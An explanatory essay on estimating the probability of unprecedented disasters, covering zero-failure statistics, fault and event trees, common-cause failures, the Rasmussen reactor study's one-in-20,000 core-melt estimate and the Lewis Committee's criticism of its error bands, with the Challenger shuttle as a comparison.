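# Estimating the Probability of Unprecedented Disasters: The Rasmussen Reactor Study, the Challenger Shuttle and AI

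## How can a probability be put on an accident that has never happened?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will fail, and with what harm, by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to the larger one. Engineers use it when a failure is too rare to estimate by counting past cases. The best-known example is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and his team estimated the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel melts after a loss of cooling, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In the 1980s, managers at the American space agency, NASA, claimed that they would lose one space shuttle in 100,000 flights, while engineers there thought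 the figure was nearer one in 100. The shuttle Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. People now trying to estimate the probability of catastrophic AI failures face the same difficulty as Rasmussen and NASA did, because the accident has not happened yet.

WASH-1400 studied light-water reactors, in which ordinary water flows past about 100 tons of uranium fuel and carries off heat to make steam for a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps must keep water on it or it melts. The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which nobody could shut off once they were lit and which dropped away after about two minutes. Its three main engines burned liquid hydrogen and oxygen for about eight and a half minutes, almost all the way to orbit.

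### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Some probabilities can be estimated by counting past events. WASH-1400 reports that motor vehicles killed 55,791 Americans in 1969, or about one person in 4,000. An insurer can use that ratio without a theory of why cars crash. In 1975 about 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States, and none had melted its fuel, so there were no core melts to count.

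The probability of an event that has never happened is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is, given the evidence, that the event will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Critics of WASH-1400 asked whether numbers that rest partly on opinion could support any conclusion. The Lewis Committee, a panel chaired by Harold Lewis that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had appointed in 1977 to review WASH-1400, answered them in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) with the example of horse racing. The odds at the start of a race are only the opinions of handicappers and bettors, yet over many races they agree remarkably well with the results.

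Handicappers have seen many races, though, and the Committee's defence of opinion applies only where experts have relevant experience. The Committee singled out the rupture of the steel vessel around the reactor core as a case where engineers had no experience and a subjective probability might be badly wrong. It also pointed out that nobody on Rasmussen's team had given an opinion on the chance of a core melt as a whole. The team used judgement for particular steps towards a melt, usually ones that the engineers making the judgement knew well.

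### What a clean record proves

Years without an accident are evidence too, and a short calculation gives their weight. Suppose an accident has the same probability p on every trial and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of getting through n trials without an accident is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so one can look for the value of p at which a clean run of that length would occur only 5% of the time:

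(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, and the shortcut is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took the rule from the Canadian statistician Hanley and urged surgeons to use it when reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They examined published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a severed major vessel. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the rate of these outcomes still ranged from four in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

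WASH-1400 cites "some 200 reactor-years" of commercial operation without melted fuel, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. Three divided by 200 is 1.5%, so the record could not rule out a melt rate as high as 1.5% per reactor-year, or one melt in about 67 reactor-years. That is 300 times the rate Rasmussen's team calculated, which was one in 20,000. To establish the team's rate from a clean record alone, operators would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, equivalent to running 100 reactors for 600 years.

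The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its risk at 3/24, or one loss in eight flights. The exact bound is 11.7% rather than 12.5%, a difference too small to matter here. NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100 and its managers at one in 100,000, and the flights could not settle which of them was right. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was still about 79%. Success was almost certain if the managers were right, so the record was weak evidence for either estimate.

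An analyst also has to decide which trials to count in n. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years, which lowers the bound to 1%. The Navy's reactors had run for about 2,000 more, experience that the Lewis Committee described as "of questionable applicability". If all of those years were free of melts and the analyst counted them, the bound would drop to about 0.13%. Whether a submarine's reactor is similar enough to a power station's to be counted is an engineering question that no statistical formula can answer.

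The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Eypasch and colleagues warn that a small series has a higher bound than a large one without being more dangerous. A regulator who treated bounds as estimates would spend the safety budget on whatever had the shortest record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, similarly object to using the 95% bound as a cautious estimate, because a deliberately high figure may backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation or decision.

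Their alternative is to start from a prior, a statement of how believable each possible value of p was before the trials began, and update it using the accident-free record. A prior meant to represent no knowledge is little help, because the result depends on which one is used. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally believable, the chance of losing the next shuttle after 24 safe flights is 1 in 26. Another standard "know-nothing" prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 1 in 50, about half as high. Winkler, Smith and Fryback conclude that analysts should put what they know into the prior, and for a reactor or a rocket most of that knowledge concerns the parts.

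### Building the number out of its parts

An analyst using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks the accident down into failures that are common enough to have records. In an imaginary plant with invented numbers, a cooling pipe leaks once in 100 years. Either of two backup pumps can replace the lost water, and each pump fails once in every 100 times that the operators need it. Both pumps run off one power supply, which fails once in every 1,000 times.

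The analyst begins with an event tree, a diagram that starts from one initiating fault and follows each safety system's success or failure to the outcome. Here the fault is the leak, and the tree splits into one branch where backup cooling works and the fuel stays covered, and another where it fails and the core melts. The frequency of a melt is the frequency of the leak, 0.01 a year, multiplied by the probability that backup cooling fails.

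An analyst can use a fault tree to estimate the probability of a failure, such as "backup cooling fails", by working back to the component failures that could cause it. Gates show how those failures combine. At an AND gate, the output fails only if every input fails, so the analyst multiplies the inputs' probabilities if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one input failing is enough, and the analyst can add the probabilities if they are small.

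We can leave out the power supply for now. Cooling then fails only if pumps A and B both fail (an AND gate), which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Multiplying this by the leak frequency gives 0.000001 core melts per year, or one in 1,000,000 years.

With the supply included, an OR gate goes above the AND gate. Cooling fails if the supply fails or if both pumps do, so its probability of failure is 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. This raises the melt frequency elevenfold, to 0.000011 a year, or about 1.1 in 100,000. Ten out of every eleven melts involve a failed power supply, even though the supply is a tenth as likely to fail as either pump.

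A failure of the electricity supply is a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several safeguards the analyst had assumed would fail independently. The multiplication at the AND gate is valid only if the pumps fail independently, and in this plant they share a supply. Adding the supply's failure rate to each pump's own rate does not correct the calculation. Each pump would then fail 1.1 times in 100, and squaring that gives about 1.2 in 10,000, which is close to the first answer. This result would be right for a plant where each pump has its own supply.

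| Plant | Chance that backup cooling fails when needed | Core melts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, supply left out of the analysis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two pumps on one shared supply | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| Three pumps on one shared supply | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| Two pumps, each with its own supply | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 1,000,000 |

A third pump would reduce the risk by only about a tenth, while a second power supply would cut it to a ninth. In a real plant, the shared cause may be a fire, an earthquake or the same maintenance error on every pump. When inspectors find a fault in one component today, analysts at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also raise the probability that identical components have the same fault. That adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the finding's assessed seriousness.

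Rasmussen's team used the same method on a far larger scale. It analysed thousands of accident paths using records of failed pumps, pipes and valves, and techniques that the Department of Defense and NASA had developed over the previous decade. Real systems are harder to analyse than the pump example. The Lewis Committee estimated that a real system has perhaps billions of possible paths from an initiating fault to an outcome, so analysts must choose a few to calculate. The gates also allow only two states, working and failed, but a real valve sometimes just leaks, and a fire may be large or small and burn for a minute or for hours.

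Then the analyst has to decide where the tree ends. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual that grew out of a course for the Commission's staff, advise stopping at the level where failure data are obtainable. A pump has a failure record, for example, but its individual screws probably do not. They treat the outer boundary as a separate choice, and perhaps the most important one. An analyst who drew it around only the two pumps would have left out the power supply and arrived at one in 1,000,000 without making any arithmetic error.

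That analysis is incomplete. A complete analysis includes every accident sequence that contributes significantly to the risk. The Lewis Committee called completeness in the mathematical sense, which would require including every sequence that could occur, impossible. It counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By that test, leaving out the power supply is a serious omission, but leaving out a path that would add one melt in 1,000,000 years to a rate of 11 in 1,000,000 years is not. However, analysts can't know the size of an omission until they find it. WASH-1400 concedes that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, and defends the list by pointing to the systematic search that produced it.

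### Medians, means and error bands

The failure rates that go into the tree are uncertain as well. Suppose three sets of records for the power supply give failure rates of one in 10,000 demands, one in 1,000 and one in 100, and the engineers find all three equally believable. The median is the middle value, one in 1,000, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The mean is the average, 0.0037, or about one in 270. It is nearly four times the median because the highest rate is so much larger than the other two. Using the mean instead of the median in the fault tree raises the melt frequency from 1.1 to 3.8 in 100,000 a year.

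Rasmussen's team nearly always used a log-normal distribution for a rate that might lie anywhere along a range. This is a bell curve drawn on a scale where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it, so the true rate is as likely to be more than five times the median as less than a fifth of it. A rate five times the median raises the average more than a rate one-fifth of the median lowers it, so the mean of a log-normal distribution is always above its median. The Lewis Committee found that some readers had mistaken the medians in WASH-1400 for means and so believed the team predicted fewer failures than it did.

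An error band is the range in which an estimate's author expects the true value to lie, often stated as a factor above and below the median. WASH-1400 puts a factor of five each way on its accident probabilities. If a log-normal band of that width has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the mean is about 1.6 times the median, and a wider band would raise the mean further for the same median. The width normally reflects doubt about the numbers that go into the tree. Doubt about the tree itself, called model uncertainty, is much harder to express as a factor.

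### Precursors

Even if an accident has never happened, some of the steps leading to it may have. An event that went part of the way to a disaster is called a precursor, and it is evidence about the disaster's probability. A hundred plants like the imaginary one would have a core melt about once in 900 years but would average one leak a year. Five leaks in the first year would give the owners good reason to doubt the 0.01 at the start of the event tree, long before a core melted.

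Precursors differ in how close they came to an accident. After a leak in the imaginary plant with everything else in order, the chance of a melt is 1.1 in 1,000. If pump A is away for repair when the leak starts, preventing a melt depends on the other pump and the power supply, and the chance is about 1.1 in 100. If the power supply has already failed, nothing in the tree can prevent a melt. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* describes a programme that grades real events in this way, by the probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong.

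Precursors can also reveal accident paths that no analyst thought of. Several hundred reactor-years had produced almost no precursors of major accidents outside those in WASH-1400, with one possible exception, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The Lewis Committee disagreed about how reassuring this was. Some members inferred that the paths Rasmussen's team had missed could add at most a small multiple to the total. Others admitted to "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

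## How did the Rasmussen study reach one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years?

When Norman Rasmussen's team began work in 1972, the best-known official study of reactor accidents was WASH-740, which gave a death toll but only a guess at how likely it was. Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote it in 1957 for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress was considering a law to compensate the public after a reactor accident and wanted to know how much that could cost. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes the study's worst case in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). A reactor suddenly loses its cooling water, the emergency cooling and the containment building both fail, 3,400 people die, and the damage comes to $7 billion.

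The AEC got its probability by polling experts, who had no operating record to consult because no commercial nuclear plant was running yet. It reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor per year and added that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

Brookhaven updated the study in 1965, and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. To put this in context, the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability. From the little operating experience available, the company concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. That upper limit allowed for as many as two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10,000 trillion years. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least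 200,000, and the AEC published neither.

### Why the AEC wanted a probability

Until 1966, engineers relied on the containment, the sealed building around a reactor, to hold whatever a melted core released. That year, experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that molten fuel could melt through the steel vessel and then breach the building. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that nuclear engineers could no longer call a disaster impossible. They had to argue that it was very unlikely, but they had no credible estimate of the probability.

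The AEC also faced outside pressure. Wellock recounts that when Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished 1965 update, the AEC refused but promised a new study. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of environmental reviews. Some AEC leaders saw the new study as a chance to reassure the public, and the agency's general manager thought it would "bury" WASH-740.

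Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the work. Rasmussen's proposal persuaded him, but he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" He had already seen a bad estimate from General Electric, which had claimed that one of its reactors had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down during a foreseeable upset, such as a loss of feedwater. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense". Rasmussen warned him that the new study's result would also lack precision.

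James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, did not want Rasmussen to calculate deaths until he had convincing probabilities. Rasmussen persuaded him in May 1973 with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects had a probability of one in a million. Wellock describes it as "more judgment than method", since Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then.

### Sixty people and two plants

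The study took three years. According to WASH-1400, it involved 60 people and various consultants, took 70 man-years of effort and cost about $4 million. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a post on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history blog, gives the cost as $3 million. Rasmussen was a part-time consultant, and Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran the project from day to day. Boeing supplied fault-tree specialists, and several national laboratories supplied engineers and data analysts.

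The team said it was independent and that the AEC gave it money and a general charter but no other direction. But according to Wellock, Ramey micromanaged parts of the study and its staffing, and he added the comparison of nuclear risks with everyday ones that later became the Executive Summary. The results of the detailed engineering were not what the commissioners expected, which suggests that Ramey did not influence that part.

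The team analysed two real reactors rather than a typical one. Surry 1 was a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water at too high a pressure to boil and uses the water's heat to make steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom 2 was a boiling-water reactor, where the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operation.

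The team then applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980. It argued that this would overstate the risk, because safety requirements had become stricter since engineers began designing Surry and Peach Bottom in 1966. The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), who reviewed a draft, were less sure. They pointed out unusual features in both plants, including part of Surry's emergency pipework, and asked the team to work out how much these features biased the result.

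### From a broken pipe to a melted core

The analysts listed every place in a plant that holds radioactive material. The core holds nearly all of it, and the storage pool for used fuel holds on average less than a twentieth as much. About 98% of the core's radioactivity stays inside the fuel as long as the fuel is cool, so a large release from the core requires the fuel to melt. This let the analysts set aside many smaller mishaps.

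Fuel overheats if the reactor loses its water or if heat builds up faster than the water can remove it. The team called the loss of water a loss-of-coolant accident and sorted pipe breaks into three sizes, from a half-inch hole to a complete break in a pipe about three feet across. It called other upsets that need a shutdown, such as losing power from the grid, "transients". Each plant had about ten transients a year, including a few planned shutdowns.

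The team had intended to use only fault trees. These worked well for estimating how often a single system fails but poorly for describing how several safety systems affect one another during an accident, so the team added event trees as a first step. In its simplified example, a large pipe breaks and four things can then work or fail: the electricity supply, the emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment building. That gives 16 possible paths. Because the other systems need electricity, the analysts could delete every path on which the power fails but another system still works, which removed about half of the 16.

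The trees allowed only success or failure, so the analysts counted a whole system as failed if too little of it worked to do its job. They also assumed that if any fuel melted, the entire core would. Both rules raise the estimated frequency of a melt.

Common-cause failures make core melts more frequent and are easy to miss. WASH-1400 describes them as the most uncertain area of the study. Earlier calculations for engineered systems had often assumed that failures were independent, which produced probabilities too low to match experience. Rasmussen's analysts therefore looked for links between failures at each stage. They found, for example, that if a large pipe broke in one part of Surry's cooling circuit, fragments from the flywheel of a main pump could disable the low-pressure emergency cooling, the system meant to deal with large pipe breaks. Allowing for this link, the team calculated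 that a large break followed by failed emergency cooling would melt the core about twice in a million reactor-years.

### Borrowed failure rates and human error

The analysts needed failure rates at the bottom of every fault tree for pumps, valves, switches and the people who worked on them. A few hundred reactor-years of experience was too little to estimate most of these rates, so the team used records from other industries, including coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants. Specialists raised the rates for parts that would have to work in hot steam and radiation after an accident. Other engineers checked whether the installed equipment in selected safety systems met its specifications, and the team adjusted some rates where it did not.

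The AEC's reviewers thought that data borrowed from other industries could make the study's failure rates too low or too high. A valve in a reactor may face harsher conditions than one in a chemical plant, or it may be better made and more carefully inspected. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's error bands allowed for these differences.

The bands typically ran from a third of the median to three times the median, or from a tenth to ten times, and a few ran from a thirtieth to thirty times. The team combined them by the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer picks a value for each failure rate from its band, calculates how often the whole system fails, and repeats the process many times with new values. The spread of the answers gives the error band for the system.

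The fault trees also included mistakes by operators and by the people who tested and maintained the equipment. After a pipe break, for example, emergency pumps first inject stored water into the reactor, and operators must then realign the system to recirculate the used water. The team found that the chance of losing this cooling after a large break depended largely on whether operators made the switch correctly. It also looked for cases where one person could make the same mistake on several components. In several systems, human and maintenance errors contributed more to the probability of failure than broken hardware did.

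The team could check its calculations only against operators' records of whole systems failing. Where such records existed, the calculated probabilities closely matched them, according to WASH-1400. The match is good evidence for the fault trees of individual systems, but it doesn't test the full sequence from leak to melt, for which nobody had any records.

### Following one small leak

The largest contributor to core melts at Surry was a leak through a hole between half an inch and two inches wide. The team's median estimate was one such leak in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency pumps can replace the lost water at high pressure, and the team calculated that a leak followed by a failure of this injection would melt the core nine times in a million reactor-years. Dividing that by the frequency of the leak gives about nine injection failures per 1,000 leaks.

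The core could also melt if injection worked but the later recirculation failed. The team estimated six such melts per million reactor-years, which implies that recirculation would fail after about six in every 1,000 leaks. Together, the two routes give 15 melts per million reactor-years. After including less likely routes and the effect of uncertainty, the team reached a median of about 20 melts per million reactor-years, or one in 50,000, for leaks of this size. The error band was about a factor of three, mostly because nobody was sure how often small leaks happen.

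In both sequences, the team expected the molten fuel to melt through the containment's concrete floor about half a day to a day after the accident began. Much of the radioactivity would then stay in the soil, and little would reach the air.

A comparison with other starting events at Surry shows why the small leak mattered more than a large one.

| Starting event | How often it happens | Core melts it causes |
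|---|---|---|
| Pipe break wider than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 3 in a million reactor-years |
| Pipe break of 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | 6 in a million |
| Pipe break of ½ to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | 20 in a million |
| Failure of two valves that protect the low-pressure cooling | 4 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 in a million |

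The study estimated that small leaks were ten times as common as large breaks. Emergency cooling was only somewhat more reliable for small leaks, so they accounted for about seven times as many of the predicted melts.

Failure of both valves was less likely, but its outcome would be worse. Surry's reactor water was at 2,250 pounds per square inch, while the pipes for its low-pressure emergency cooling were designed for only 600. Two one-way valves in a row kept the high pressure out of those pipes. Operators had no way to detect that one valve had failed, so the plant could run for a long time with only the other holding. If that one ruptured too, the pressure would almost certainly burst the pipes. The reactor would lose its water and its low-pressure emergency cooling at the same time, and the break would be outside the containment, with a direct path to the open air.

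This sequence caused only a small share of Surry's core melts, but it dominated the probability of the large releases. The team calculated that testing each valve separately every month would make the accident about 20 times less likely. Other plants might not have had this weakness, because the AEC's reviewers had listed Surry's pipework here as unusual.

### From melted fuel to deaths

The team had about 1,000 sequences that ended in a core melt. It sorted those for Surry into 38 groups with similar physical processes, and a computer program estimated how much of each radioactive substance would escape in each group. The analysts then condensed the results into nine release categories for the pressurised-water reactor. A similar exercise for the boiling-water reactor produced five.

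In Surry's category 1, molten fuel falls into water at the bottom of the vessel and makes steam so violently that debris breaks through the containment roof. In category 7, the core melts through the floor, and in categories 8 and 9 it does not melt. To allow for errors in sorting accidents into categories, the analysts moved 10% of each category's probability into the next larger category and 10% into the next smaller one. This raised category 6's probability from less than one in a million a year to six in a million, mainly because of the share from category 7. The AEC's reviewers objected that the team had not shown that this adjustment covered the uncertainty in the size of a release.

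In the last stage, the team worked out who would be exposed, using weather records from six sites and census figures for the land around 68 existing and planned reactor sites. It assumed that people living downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate, at speeds based on past American evacuations. The team also estimated how likely a given dose of radiation was to kill, and put the chance of an early death at 50% for a dose of 510 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A computer then took 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population, and multiplied the three probabilities for each.

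The study estimated that a core melt would most likely cause less than one death and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The probability of an accident that killed ten or more people was about one in three million per reactor per year, and for 1,000 or more deaths it was one in 100 million. The worst outcome was 3,300 deaths, almost the same toll as in WASH-740, but the study also estimated its probability, at about one in a billion.

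### The estimate and its error band

The study's median estimate was about six core melts in 100,000 reactor-years for Surry and three in 100,000 for Peach Bottom. The average of the two is the well-known figure of about one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The August 1974 draft had estimated one in 17,000 reactor-years.

The team's error band was a factor of five each way, which for core melt gives a range from one in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. The AEC's reviewers noted that the draft included no calculation to support its stated uncertainty in the final risks, and the Lewis Committee later found the error bands far too narrow.

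Reviewers also disagreed with the median itself, some thinking it too high and others too low. The AEC staff thought the true frequency of core melts was substantially lower than the team's figure, partly because the trees treated partial failures as total ones. They also calculated that using medians instead of means made the probabilities too low by a factor of about two.

Earthquakes were another possible source of error. In the draft, the team put the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design standard at between one in 10,000 and one in a million a year. They estimated that a quake at that standard would lead to a core melt between one time in 10 and one time in 100. Multiplying the high ends of these ranges gives one melt in 100,000 years, a fifth of the team's total, while the low ends give one in 100 million. The team considered earthquakes unimportant and left them out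 of the total. The AEC's reviewers called the team's treatment of earthquakes "too shallow to justify the conclusions reached", but the team still treated the contribution as small in the final report.

Regulators had built their rules around a few severe accidents, such as the sudden break of the largest pipe, and assumed that a plant that could survive them could survive smaller ones. The team found that small leaks, transients and human error were more important. At Surry, the most important transients were those in which the plant lost both the grid supply and its own generators, leaving it unable to remove heat from the core. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States also began with minor faults.

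The total was also a surprise. Officials had long said that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, and the new figure was 50 times higher. According to Wellock, even Rasmussen had not expected this. A study meant only to reassure the public would probably not have produced such a figure, which is a reason to take the engineering seriously, whatever one thinks of how the AEC presented it.

### Comparisons in the Executive Summary

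Most readers met the study through its 12-page Executive Summary, which said much less about the surprise. The summary compares the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. It puts the chance of a person living in the general vicinity of a reactor dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. An average American's yearly chance of dying was one in 4,000 for a motor accident and one in two million for lightning. The summary describes fires, explosions, plane crashes and other non-nuclear events as about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. It gives reactor accidents and meteorites the same chance of killing 1,000 or more people, one in a million a year.

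A footnote says that the graphs count only deaths soon after an accident. Most of the other events kill people quickly, and Rasmussen's team said it had no comparable figures for their long-term harm. But radiation can also cause cancer decades later, and leaving this out changes the comparison a great deal. For a core melt with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year, the summary's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths. They also give 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, which would add up to several thousand. The team pointed out that about 17,000 cancers a year would occur anyway among the ten million people exposed, so the increase would be hard to detect. The toll would still be much larger than the one in the graphs.

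The figure of one in five billion is an average for people living within about 25 miles of a reactor, so it doesn't show how the risk differs between someone next to the plant and someone 20 miles away. The AEC's reviewers asked the team to show how the risk varied with distance. The summary also puts figures from long records, such as those for plane crashes, beside calculated figures for accidents that had never happened, though notes under the graphs give error bands for both.

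The Rasmussen study could not prove that it had included every accident, but it gave three reasons why it had probably not missed an important one: the team had identified every significant source of radioactivity in a plant, a large release could happen only if fuel melted, and engineers understood the physical processes that could melt it. These are good reasons to think the team knew that a serious accident would have to involve melted fuel, but they are weaker evidence that it had found every event that could start one.

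The team left deliberate acts out of the probability. Many people had asked it to consider sabotage, but it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. The team also said that reactors would be difficult to sabotage in a way that harmed many people.

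## What did the Lewis Committee conclude about the error bands?

Criticism of WASH-1400 began more than a year before the final report, when Rasmussen's team circulated a draft in August 1974. The team received about 1,800 pages of comments from about 90 organisations and individuals, according to its *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the study that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published. Those that put a lot of work into their reviews included the Environmental Protection Agency, the Union of Concerned Scientists (a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety claims) and a study group of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body.

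The comments changed the team's estimates of the harm an accident would do much more than its estimates of how often one would happen. The predicted number of delayed cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the team corrected the value it had used for how quickly radioactive caesium weathers away. The draft's error band was only a factor of three each way, so the size of the change was an early sign that the bands were too narrow.

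The final report did not settle the argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), a 200-page review with thirteen contributors, disputed the study's case for reactor safety. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, held hearings on the study in 1976 and wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. He later explained them in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion. Supporters of a law limiting nuclear companies' liability for accidents had used the study to help pass it, and Udall thought they were treating the study as a stronger assurance of safety than it was.

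The NRC responded by setting up the Lewis Committee in July 1977, named after Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. His six colleagues included Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had been associated with the study, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, who had criticised it. Walter Loewenstein came from the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, and William Rowe from the Environmental Protection Agency. In a staff briefing recorded in an unofficial transcript (NRC 1978), an official told the commissioners that the members ranged from "ardent supporters to passionate critics". Any conclusion all seven accepted therefore deserves more weight than a review by either side.

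### Too high, too low or just too precise?

Lewis and colleagues reported in September 1978 that they could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated". They said the study's factor of five was too small, but they could not say by how much and had no time to work out a better number.

The committee couldn't tell whether the figure itself was too high or too low because it had found errors in both directions and couldn't weigh them against each other. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, and regulators' cautious habits had influenced many of its assumptions, both of which would make the estimate too high. It also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures and might have missed whole accident sequences, which would make the estimate too low.

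Lewis said on television that the review did not mean nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". He added that he thought Rasmussen agreed the study had understated its uncertainty.

### The three control rods

The Committee's clearest example of false precision was a calculation about control rods. These rods shut down a boiling-water reactor by sliding into the core and absorbing neutrons, which stops the chain reaction. Rasmussen's analysts wanted to estimate the probability that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. They knew from experience that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), but they had too little data on rods failing together, and the real system was too complicated to calculate. They therefore made two simple models of it.

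In the lower model, the rods fail independently, so the chance that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. In the upper model, whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that all three fail, which gives 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The analysts claimed some experimental support for the 1% figure.

There is a standard way to combine models when nobody knows which is right. Let P(M) be the failure probability that model M gives, and Q(M) be how strongly the experts believe that M is the correct model. The overall probability is the average of the models' answers, weighted by belief:

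P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

This takes model uncertainty into account, but it works only if the list of models covers every possibility without overlap. The analysts could not write such a list. They assumed instead that belief followed a log-normal curve and that their two models lay equally far from its middle, one above and one below. The middle of that curve is the geometric mean of the two answers, the square root of their product:

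√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This is the "square-root bounding model", and it gave a probability of one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They called the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think that the two models were equally far from the truth or that belief followed a log-normal curve. An ordinary bell curve would have its middle at the simple average of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, which is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The Committee rounded this to about 10⁻⁶. The estimate from the same two models can therefore be one in a billion or about one in a million, depending on a choice of curve for which the analysts had no evidence.

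An implausibly low lower bound also pulls the method's estimate down. If the analysts had dropped the one-in-a-trillion model and used a lower bound of 10⁻⁸, the square root would have given 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher than before, even though nobody had learned anything new about control rods. The simple average would barely change, because it depends almost entirely on the upper model.

The Committee did not think this calculation affected the study's overall results more than the others did. It had caused the most controversy because it was so well defined mathematically. On other issues, each side could only say that the other was wrong, but on this one the critics could prove their point.

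The Committee thought the NRC's staff later produced a better estimate by starting from an actual failure. Operators at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found during a test that the shutdown system did not work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance of the system being broken when it was needed was about 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times WASH-1400's estimate. A single failure is weak evidence too, because it is compatible with a true rate about five times higher or 20 times lower, but at least the width of that range can be calculated.

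Where theory was this uncertain, the Committee preferred the analyst to give an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. The bounds should be narrow enough to be useful, and the analyst should carry them through every later step to see how they affect the result.

### Uncertainty that never reached the final figure

Rasmussen's team had not always done this. The answers from its two control-rod models differed by a factor of a million, but the calculation reduced them to one number, which the Committee said hid the uncertainty. The Committee found similar omissions for some of the ways a containment building can fail and for the biological effects of radiation.

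Many of the inputs were also uncertain, and the team sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from only a few data points. Lewis and colleagues accepted that an analyst must use the data that exist, but they wanted the final band to include the extra uncertainty. They were less concerned that the team had fitted log-normal curves to almost everything, including some data that did not look log-normal at all. They judged that the poor fits they had seen would put an estimate out by a factor of two, or three at most, which was within the study's stated errors.

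WASH-1400 had defended its fault trees with a graph of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rates were within a factor of four of the observed ones. The Committee pointed out that these cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, where one component with a known failure rate determines the result. The graph was therefore little evidence that fault trees could predict failures in the complicated systems that protect a reactor core.

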